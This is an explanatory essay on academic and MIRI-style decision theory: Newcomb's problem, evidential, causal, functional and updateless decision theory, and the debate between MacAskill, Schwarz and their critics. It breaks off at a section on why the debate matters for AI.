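# Academic Decision Theory as a Philosopher's Route into AI Alignment

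## Newcomb's problem and four theories of rational choice

Decision theory is the study of what it is rational to choose, given what one believes and wants. Since about 2010, philosophers have shared the subject with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, along with writers around them, developed theories of rational choice that they believed mattered for alignment. The philosopher William MacAskill observed that many people in MIRI's circle took these theories very seriously, that academic decision theorists did not, and that the two sides had hardly debated in public. His paper *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) was meant to open that debate, and it mostly disagrees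 with MIRI's work. Because the questions are philosophical and MIRI's motive was AI, some people have hoped that the debate might lead philosophers into alignment work.

Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent wants it. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability if the agent does the act. If dollars measure utility, as they do in all the examples below, a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $50 has an expected utility of $5.

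The disagreement is over what "if one does the act" means. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives the example of someone who can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learn that she took the $1, you will guess that she had a reason; perhaps a man nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she actually took the $100, she would have been poorer had she taken the $1. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probabilities one would have on learning of the act, so it recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probabilities of what the act would bring about, so it recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The two theories usually recommend the same act.

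### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which theories of rational choice recommend different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in B if and only if she predicted one-boxing. The contents of B will not change now.

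A follower of EDT treats her own choice as a clue to what B contains. Given that she takes one box, B is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, B is only 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs she would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 50.05%.

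A follower of CDT starts from some probability *p* that B is already full, and her choice cannot affect *p*. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) illustrates this with a box B that has no back, so a friend behind it can see what is inside and would want you to take both boxes whatever she sees.

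But causal decision theorists almost always leave with $1,000, while one-boxers leave with $1 million. The usual defence is that the predictor rewards irrationality, so a rational person has no reason to blame herself for leaving with less.

### Trouble for both theories

That defence would be easier to dismiss if EDT did well in other problems. In the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people love smoking, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and people without it get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion. These numbers match those of Newcomb's problem. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, a follower of EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000,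 so she refrains. But refraining does nothing for her health, because it doesn't change whether she has the lesion. She gives up $1,000 only to have better evidence about her health. David Lewis called this kind of choice "an irrational policy of managing the news". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with the charge but think Lewis chose a bad example in Newcomb's problem, where theories quite unlike EDT also favour taking one box.

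Defenders of EDT answer the lesion problem with what philosophers call the tickle defence. Someone who loves smoking can presumably feel the craving, and once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares largely concede the point, describe the whole problem as "badly confused", and put more weight on a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would mean $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to ask her for $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. When she receives the letter, a follower of EDT reasons that paying means no termites and refusing means termites, so she pays. Her payment has no effect on the termites, and anyone who can predict her this well can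 get money from her again in the same way.

CDT has bad cases too. In one, an agent and her psychological twin are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way. Neither can influence the other, so defecting pays each twin $1,000 more whatever the other does. If both follow CDT, they therefore defect and get $1,000 each. Lewis showed in 1979 that this twin prisoner's dilemma has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place. Many decision theorists accept defection as the rational choice. Others, including Soares and Fallenstein in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), object that the twins' choices are bound to match, so neither twin should consider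 the possibility that one cooperates while the other defects.

In a stranger case, the predictor is Death, who is never wrong and will be in whichever city he has foreseen the agent will be in tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. If she follows CDT and expects to stay, she thinks she would live if she fled, but once she expects to flee, she thinks she would live if she stayed. Suppose she is then offered, for $1, a random coin that even Death cannot predict. Using it to choose a city would give her a real 50% chance of survival, worth half a million dollars to her, but she turns it down. Her calculation assumes that Death's location does not vary with hers, so simply picking a city seems to give her even odds or better, although she knows it doesn't. This seems to many readers the most damaging of the cases, because the agent's calculation contradicts her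 own beliefs.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of EDT respect too many correlations when they imagine acting differently, and followers of CDT too few. A better theory would keep the link between choice and prediction but drop the link between smoking and the lesion. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that nobody can consistently do this, since one-boxers are also committed to not smoking. Yudkowsky found a difference between the cases that even a causal decision theorist must recognise. She would gladly bind herself to one-boxing if offered the chance well in advance, because her pledge would cause the predictor to fill the box, but she would see no point in binding herself never to smoke.

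Functional decision theory (FDT) tries to say what the difference consists in. An agent's deliberation takes in beliefs, goals and observations and yields an act, so one can think of her as a physical implementation of a mathematical function, which always has the same output for the same input. Other things may implement that function too. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe don't affect each other, but if both work and one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds when two physical systems compute the same function and the behaviour of both depends on that function's output. If two calculators merely happen to be pink, their colours are not related in this way, because the second would still have been pink if the first had been green.

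When she chooses, a follower of FDT considers each possible output of the function she is computing. She supposes that the function has that output, lets everything that depends on it vary accordingly, holds the rest of the world fixed, and evaluates the result. She then acts on the output with the best result. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarizes this as picking the output with "the best effects across all instances of that algorithm".

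In the twin prisoner's dilemma, supposing "cooperate" means supposing that both twins cooperate, so the agent cooperates. Newcomb's predictor is not a copy of the agent but has an accurate model of how she decides, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider enough for the same reasoning to apply. Supposing that the function outputs "two boxes" means supposing that the predictor foresaw this and left B empty. The values are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one box. When she imagines choosing differently, she imagines the predictor's accurate model of her differing too, but she doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

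A lesion, by contrast, contains no model of anyone's reasoning. Its probability is the same whether the function outputs "smoke" or "refrain", so she smokes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal treatment, the lesion changes what people want, so people with it compute a different function from people without it, and the agent cannot tell which function is hers. Smoking is then better by $1,000 times the probability that she has the lesion. A follower of CDT would also smoke, but would calculate a larger advantage.

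The philosopher Ben Levinstein joined Soares in a more compact defence of the theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, state EDT and CDT in a common notation, and Yudkowsky and Soares's equation for FDT fits the same mould:

```
EDT:   U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)
CDT:   U(a) = Σ P(s | do(act = a)) × u(a, s)
FDT:   U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × u(a, s)
```

Here *a* is an act, *s* is a state of the world such as "box B is full", *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* in that state, and the sum is over all states. The three formulas differ only in the probability term. In EDT it is the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act. The "do" in the other two comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting a variable directly, regardless of what normally determines it, and letting only what is downstream of it change. For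 CDT the variable is the agent's physical act, and "downstream" means "among its effects". For FDT the variable is the output of the decision function, given the agent's beliefs *P*, her observations *x* and a graph *G*, which is her map of what depends on what, including what depends on the outputs of functions.

Here *p* is the probability that the box is full, and *c* is the probability of cancer before the agent deliberates. The three theories fill in that term as follows.

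| Theory | Box B is full, supposing one box / two boxes | Cancer, supposing she refrains / smokes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 99% / 1% | 1% / 99% |
| CDT | *p* / *p* | *c* / *c* |
| FDT | 99% / 1% | *c* / *c* |

### Supposing what cannot be so

FDT's row of the table relies on counterpossibles, suppositions that something logically or mathematically impossible is true, and nobody has worked out how to reason about them in general. If a function's output for a given input is "one box", that is necessarily so, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. A follower of FDT who considers "two boxes" is therefore doing something like asking what else would be true if that sum were 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general account of this, and call it the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. Their equation works only once somebody supplies the graph *G*. Pearl showed how to infer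 causal graphs from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for inferring how things depend on functions. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges the same gap and adds that the theory needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are, since real twins and real predictors are never exact.

They consider avoiding the difficulty by having the agent ask "What if I used a different function?", which is at least a possible supposition. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would still have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like another one, which is again impossible. In the end they argue that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from an unproved conjecture that may well be false.

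The comparison is limited because a mathematician can explore a conjecture when she doesn't yet know that it is false. Earlier work at MIRI shows how a reasoner who does know can go wrong. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the algorithm outputs this, the result is that", and picks the output with the best provable result. Suppose it evaluates a trivial algorithm that always outputs "Low". One can prove that the algorithm never outputs "Medium". Since anything follows from a falsehood, one can also prove that if it outputs "Medium", the best possible result follows. The procedure may then recommend "Medium" although "High" pays more. This problem disappears when the procedure evaluates its own output, as long as arithmetic is consistent, but Soares and Fallenstein did not regard that as a solution. *Operationalizing FDT*, a later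 attempt on the Alignment Forum, uses tools from causal inference to define which logical facts are downstream of which, but one step of its construction still relies on the user's intuition.

### Updateless decision theory

The remaining theory came out of a puzzle about observation. In Gary Drescher's 2006 version of Newcomb's problem, box B is transparent too, so the agent sees what it contains before choosing. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Here followers of EDT and CDT agree that an agent who sees the million should take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor can foresee that choice, so these agents nearly always find box B empty.

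Updateless decision theory (UDT) has the agent choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each thing she might observe. She picks the policy that seems best by the beliefs she held before she observed anything, then does what it prescribes. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the policy "take only B if it is full, and both if it is empty" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The policy "take both whatever I see" is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So when she sees that B is full, she leaves the other $1,000 behind, even though she can see it too. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both is the rational choice here, although nearly everybody who makes it ends up with $1,000.

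Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the case has exactly the same structure as Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, about which many people have the opposite intuition. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will rescue her only if she will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. An agent who follows EDT or CDT would see nothing to gain by paying once she was in the city. The driver knows this and leaves her in the desert.

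Wei Dai proposed UDT on the forum LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program that receives a string containing all its memories and sense data and must return another string. The physical world is a larger program that runs the algorithm, perhaps in several places, and the algorithm should return whatever makes the larger program go best. It still takes into account possibilities that its observations exclude. In Dai's main example, counterfactual mugging, a coin lands heads and a predictor asks for $100. Had the coin landed tails, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to any agent it predicted would hand over the $100 on heads. An AI that starts with $100 and faces a perfect predictor averages $5,050 if it is disposed to pay and $100 if it is not. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing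 the coin land heads, when paying only loses it money.

Dai soon found a flaw in the first version of the theory, which chose an act separately for each observation. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses $10 or $20, but she gets nothing unless her choice matches what she would have chosen had the coin landed the other way. If she expects that she would have chosen $10 then, she may choose $10 now as well. Choosing a whole policy at once removes the problem. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) gives a formula in which the agent scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, keeps the best one, and only then looks up the input she has received.

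FDT and UDT agree on the transparent boxes because a follower of FDT does not update her probabilities on what she sees. Her observation determines only whether she is choosing the function's output for "full" or for "empty". Yudkowsky and Soares's equation ranges over acts, but they say that they prefer the version with policies. The theories differ in how they handle the impossible supposition. FDT, as they formulate it, uses Pearl's surgery on a graph. Dai would rather treat "this program returns that output" as a mathematical statement the agent is still unsure of, and condition on it much as a follower of EDT conditions on her act. This difference can change the verdict. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) argues that two agents with similar but not identical algorithms can count on cooperating under the conditional version but not under the causal one.

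Many of these ideas are older than their names. David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing by whole policies, Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) explored related ideas, and Christopher Meacham published a decision procedure close to Dai's in 2010. Yudkowsky outlined timeless decision theory online in 2009 and wrote it up at length in 2010. It includes the idea that one chooses the logical output of an algorithm, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached independently in a 2012 paper. Dai wrote the 2009 post partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish soon. A draft of Levinstein and Soares's paper, which a commenter quotes in the LessWrong thread *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, describes FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's.

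### The argument from utility

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer FDT mainly because its followers get more of what they want. They add that a follower of CDT who foresaw a Newcomb-like problem, in which her decision is evidence about something she cares about but does not cause it, would change herself to stop following CDT if she could. They think a theory of rational choice is unlikely to be correct if, by its own standards, its followers should replace it. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time but don't consider it irrational.

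Their most striking illustration is a blackmail case. A blackmailer holds a secret that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She starts a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000, but only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Followers of EDT and CDT get blackmailed because they would pay, since by then the choice is between losing a thousand dollars and losing a million. A follower of FDT would refuse, so a perfect predictor leaves her alone. If the blackmailer sometimes wrongly expects payment, refusing has an expected loss of $1,000,000 times the error rate, so it remains the better policy as long as the blackmailer errs less than once in a thousand cases. At an error rate of 0.09%, the expected loss is $900, compared with $1,000 for paying. But a victim who is blackmailed by mistake must still refuse and lose the million.

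No theory wins in every problem. A mind reader could pay a million dollars to people who follow EDT and nothing to anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem, not on the theory she uses to decide. They know of no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. But they have no formal definition of fairness, and they explain why one is hard to find. In a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of an FDT agent would, the outcome depends only on behaviour, yet a follower of FDT always loses.

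## What philosophers objected to, and the replies

The philosophers MacAskill and Schwarz answered Yudkowsky and Soares in detail, MacAskill in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* and Schwarz in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Both doubt that followers of FDT reliably get more of what they want, and both describe cases in which a follower seems to knowingly give up utility.

### Bomb

In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulated agent took Right. Such predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The predictor left a note explaining that the prediction was Right and the bomb is therefore in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe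 and nobody will ever predict her choices again, so she has no reputation to protect.

A follower of FDT takes Left, because if her function's output were "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, the box would hold no bomb, and she would save $100. Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100.

MacAskill argues from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would give her should take the act that gives her the most. The agent in Bomb is certain of both, and Right gives her more, so he concludes that she should take Right and that a theory that recommends Left is wrong.

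The calculation comes out differently if it is done before the prediction. A policy of taking Left does no harm unless the predictor errs, so its expected harm is the badness of burning to death divided by 10²⁴. A policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb costs $100 almost every time. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. Some people would refuse to put any price on such a death. But a commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that most people would also refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried the same tiny risk, a choice that has nothing to do with FDT.

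Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied in a comment on the same post that a decision problem needs a "construction", a specified way of predictably putting agents into it, and that we should score agents by how well they do given the chances in that construction. Under the chances MacAskill describes, an agent who would take Left does better with odds of a trillion trillion to one. Demski compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who accepts excellent odds, loses, and says the bet now looks irrational. A bomb and a fee with no predictor would be a different problem for a follower of FDT.

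Other commenters attacked Guaranteed Payoffs itself. Stuart Armstrong noted that the agent in Parfit's hitchhiker problem also has no uncertainty once she reaches the city, so the principle forbids her to pay the driver. Vaniver, who worked at MIRI, imagined a predictor who bets $2 against the agent's $1 on a fair coin, but pays out only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after a loss. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents a bet on average, while one who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing and so never collects after winning. A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still call refusal the rational act. But the examples show that the principle is not a neutral premise, because anyone who thinks it rational to pay the driver already rejects it.

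Wei Dai conceded more than Demski did. Dai's comment points out that it is ambiguous what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, so an agent who does see a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake, and even a follower of UDT takes Right. If the simulation did see a bomb, an agent looking at one can't tell whether she is the simulation. Armstrong thinks she should then take Left, since on the stated odds she almost certainly is. But she should take Right if she cares only about herself, whichever of the two she turns out to be. Left kills her if she is real, and if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her because she will stop existing once she has made it.

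UDT cannot give this answer, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without specifying which person in them is "me". Dai considers this a problem for a theory of human choice, since people plausibly do have such values. Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but replied that she had not done so, and admitted not knowing how to show that choosing Right was then irrational.

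Schwarz gives a blackmail case with no simulation and much lower stakes. The victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely reliably, though not infallibly, and the victim is certain she will never be in this position again. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. Someone who would refuse to pay would probably not have been blackmailed, but the victim can no longer avoid the blackmail. A LessWrong commenter called dxu answered that the victim might be a hypothetical person whose reaction the blackmailer is considering, and that her choice determines whether she is real or hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He also concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

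Demski's point about long odds does not cover every case. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagined a predictor who simulates the agent while the whole world is asleep. He wakes her only if he foresees that, thirty years later, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit, and he is right 99.9% of the time. Followers of FDT actually lose their legs in this case, but they also wake up, while nearly everyone who would refuse stays asleep. This has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of $1,000 and thirty years in place of the drive. Anyone who would pay the driver but refuse to cut off the leg therefore has to find some other difference between the cases.

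Critics and defenders still disagree about whether to judge an act by the probabilities before or after the evidence came in. These cases count against UDT as much as against FDT, since neither theory has the agent update on what she sees.

### Predictors who do not model the agent

A follower of FDT takes one box only if the prediction depends on the function she computes. But a predictor need not know anything about that function. In MacAskill's example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, so the predictor only has to know where the agent comes from. The predictor might instead know how the agent has acted before. Either clue can make the prediction accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, but a follower of FDT treats the match between prediction and choice as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this,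 so FDT recommends two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Yet the intuition in favour of one box, which was supposed to motivate the theory, did not seem to depend on the predictor's method.

Most of the replies accept the verdict and deny that it is embarrassing. Armstrong says that if nationality determines what is in the box, of course one should take both. Demski is more sympathetic to the objection, because some formal models of such theories take two boxes more often than their designers would like. Demski also suggests that the link might be partial. If, say, 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that affects how they choose, an agent who imagines choosing differently should imagine those Scots choosing differently too.

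A causal decision theorist can reach nearly the same verdicts without FDT. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues that a predictor could use statistical patterns today to predict choices accurately enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, and that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which identifies a mind with what a process does rather than what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell that it was a simulation. CDT then recommends taking one box, because if the chooser is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill that box.

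Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Taking one box then has an expected gain of $500,000 and an expected loss of $500. This argument works only if the simulated chooser cares how much money the real one gets, so it would not persuade the purely selfish agent in Dai's comment. Even so, if Neal is right, Newcomb's problem gives much less reason to abandon CDT than Yudkowsky and Soares believed.

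MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendation must change abruptly between nearly identical cases. In one case, a physical process, like the smoking lesion, makes people take one box and also causes money to be in it. A follower of FDT takes both boxes. In another, someone examines the process, works out what the agent will do, and fills the box accordingly. Here the follower takes one box. We can construct a series of cases between these two in which the person examining the process understands it slightly better each time, and it seems implausible that such a small change could alter what is rational.

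Vaniver answered that choices often change abruptly. If one of two hotels raises its price a cent at a time, at some point a traveler switches to the other. But the two hotels are about equally good at that point, whereas in MacAskill's series the advantage of taking one box over taking two could jump by hundreds of thousands of dollars. The reply therefore works only if the box's contents can depend on the function's output to varying degrees. Let *q* be the probability that the box is full if the output is "one box", minus the probability that it is full if the output is "two boxes". Taking one box is better when *q* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means *q* is above 0.1%. If *q* rises smoothly along the series, the switch comes where the two options are worth the same.

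The source of *q* is unclear. Bentham's Bulldog considers the obvious option, which is to base it on how much more likely a full box would seem after learning what one's algorithm outputs. But this brings back the correlation with the smoking lesion, so the agent gives up smoking for no benefit. Counting only correlations with other algorithms does not help, because the lesion might work through an algorithm that detects it and then both harms the agent's health and makes her more likely to smoke. Setting *q* this way gives an updateless form of EDT. This is a bigger problem for FDT than for UDT, because Dai preferred to condition on outputs anyway, but an updateless evidential theory still has the smoking lesion problem.

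### Algorithms and impossible suppositions

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function if the foreign sign marks a positive number. MacAskill thinks there are only the two physical processes and our ways of interpreting them. On this view, whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm, and hence whether she should take one box, depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

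The usual accounts of physical computation make this problem worse, because on these accounts a process runs every algorithm that can be mapped onto it. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. She would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined choosing differently.

Armstrong replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that the outputs of each can be translated into those of the other, and that FDT requires nothing more. A simulation that outputs "deux boîtes" serves as well as one that outputs "two boxes", and the problem itself determines which translation is relevant. This answers the objection about the minus signs but not the one about the economy, which Demski calls one of the main obstacles to a satisfactory account. Demski replies that other people also need facts about which computation a physical system is running. Anyone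 who thinks that minds are computations needs such facts to say whether an organism is suffering. Neal's argument for taking one box also relies on them, because it assumes that the simulation has the same experience as the person.

Even with a settled account of algorithms, FDT would need counterpossibles, which Schwarz considers more problematic than Yudkowsky and Soares did. A mathematician who supposes, for the sake of a proof, that there is a largest prime accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars, because anything follows from a contradiction.

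Supposing a false output can also make an agent's probabilities incoherent. If she is certain of some claims, she must also be certain of whatever they entail. She breaks this rule if she supposes the false output while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails a different output. Joyce proved a theorem that derives the causal rule for choosing from simpler conditions on preference, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that it carries over to FDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem requires probabilities to stay coherent under supposition. He also asks whether FDT's outputs in other problems would stay the same if its output in this problem were different. If they would not, an agent might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

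Demski's partial answer about probability is logical induction, a method from MIRI for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It keeps many virtues of ordinary probability without requiring certainty about everything that follows from what one knows, but so far it has yielded only conditional probabilities of the kind EDT uses. Demski says the general difficulty is serious enough to seem damning if another theory could avoid it. Demski at first argued that CDT could not, since physics is mathematics, but later withdrew that argument. Schwarz thinks CDT does avoid the difficulty, because when he imagines taking one box, he also imagines his decision function outputting "one box", which is not impossible.

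UDT avoids these objections in the many cases that can be written as a single-player game, drawn as a tree of chance events and choices. The tree specifies how the predictor's moves depend on the player's policy, so the player can compare policies without supposing anything impossible or asking whether two processes run the same algorithm. The objections apply again when one uses UDT for programs running in a physical world, as Dai originally did.

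### Who gets the most utility

MacAskill's last objection is to the argument from utility. A chess player wins by checkmate, but she will play badly if she thinks only about checkmate, so she follows rules such as keeping her queen back early on. Moral philosophers similarly separate a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right, from a decision procedure, the method an agent should use to choose. MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness for acts. But Yudkowsky and Soares mostly compare theories by how much utility agents get over their lives if they follow them, which ranks decision procedures.

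If that is the question, Schwarz says, FDT is not a rival of CDT. The best procedure also depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, almost any other procedure would be better. For humans, the best procedure would consist largely of rules of thumb, because nobody's brain can do the calculations these theories require. Restricting the contest to "fair" problems doesn't help, Schwarz notes, because a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair on the grounds that what the agent receives depends on what is already in the box, which she can't control.

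Demski agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares left their standard unclear but thinks UDT has a clear one, which is the highest expected utility by the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill had objected to a version of this standard with the example of someone who expects to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, then tastes both and prefers hummus. By her earlier probabilities, he says, she should still choose avocado. Demski answers that one should score policies, and that even by those earlier probabilities "eat whichever I turn out to like" beats "eat avocado regardless". The standard is exact for single-player games, and no single-player problem can be unfair by it. But it does not yet cover games with several players or uncertainty about mathematics, and it gives a causal decision theorist no reason to judge acts by earlier probabilities.

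Demski also shares Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that CDT sometimes recommends its own replacement. Demski's *Understanding Trust* treats a theory that does this as in some sense inconsistent. MacAskill's distinction between criteria of rightness and decision procedures suggests a reply, since a criterion can recommend a different procedure without contradicting itself.

Schwarz also denies that followers of FDT always do better over their lives. In his case Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, while a follower of CDT in his place has none and is happier. One reader replied that FDT at least makes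 its followers more likely to exist. Yudkowsky and Soares could also call the case unfair, since choosing not to have children threatens a son's existence only if he follows the same theory as his father. Dai's UDT has the same problem, because the father's choice is another run of the son's program.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes a measure of performance that all sides could apply, namely the average utility that would result if a policymaker made everyone in a population follow a given theory. On Sjölander's definition, a follower of CDT chooses the act with the best average effect in the population, while a follower of "personal decision theory" (PDT) chooses the act that she believes would be best for her. Suppose that smoking would be better for 60% of people and worse for 40%. Everyone would smoke under CDT, including the 40% for whom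 it is the worse choice, whereas under PDT each person would do what suits her.

Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than PDT if agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses and a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. The first assumption means that each follower of PDT knows exactly what every act would bring her, so it would be surprising if she could do better. Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. PDT and CDT both recommend taking two boxes there. Sjölander shows that they beat EDT only if switching people from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor foresees two boxes by less than *x*/*z*, where *x* is the small sum and *z* the large one. With $1,000 and $1,000,000 that is 0.1%, the same threshold as for *q* above. FDT is not among the theories compared,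 but under Sjölander's simplifying assumptions every theory that recommends one box scores the same as EDT.

MacAskill would rather keep CDT and extend it. His "global CDT" evaluates characters, rules and dispositions, as well as acts, by their expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person you are. Demski replies that one can also evaluate an algorithm's output for a given input, and that the best output in Bomb is then "Left".

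Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, two clones who both stay silent get one year each, two who both confess get five each, and if only one confesses, she goes free while the other gets ten. A prisoner who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own should stay silent. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever she does, and if the clone stays silent, her own silence cuts the total from ten years to two. A proud blackmail victim who would rather be ruined than submit has reason to refuse. Such agents still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation almost never arises. His proposal explains why cooperative people do well, but Yudkowsky and Soares were asking whether selfish people should cooperate, and it doesn't show that they should.

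A post from July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, offers the two sides a compromise. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to not paying a blackmailer. So one might commit now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. Anyone who managed this would act as FDT recommends, including taking Left in Bomb, without having to believe that the act was rational when she performed it. The post argues that this is better than global CDT because a disposition covers only the situations one took into account when forming it. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging was bound to land heads. Once an agent knows this, global CDT gives her no reason to pay for the sake of tails, but the general commitment still does.

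As the post says, it is an empirical question whether a person could keep such a commitment in front of a live bomb. The difficulties about partial dependence also remain, because an agent who makes the commitment still has to work out how someone similar but not identical to her would have responded to each commitment she might have made.

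## What the debate has to do with AI systems

People give several reasons why this debate matters for AI. Some hope that decision theory will clear up confusions about what good reasoning is. Others point out that whoever builds an AI has to settle how it will make choices. A third argument is that AI systems will actually face Newcomb-like problems, because anyone who has a program can copy it, simulate it and predict what it will do. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and they need different evidence.

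### Understanding good reasoning

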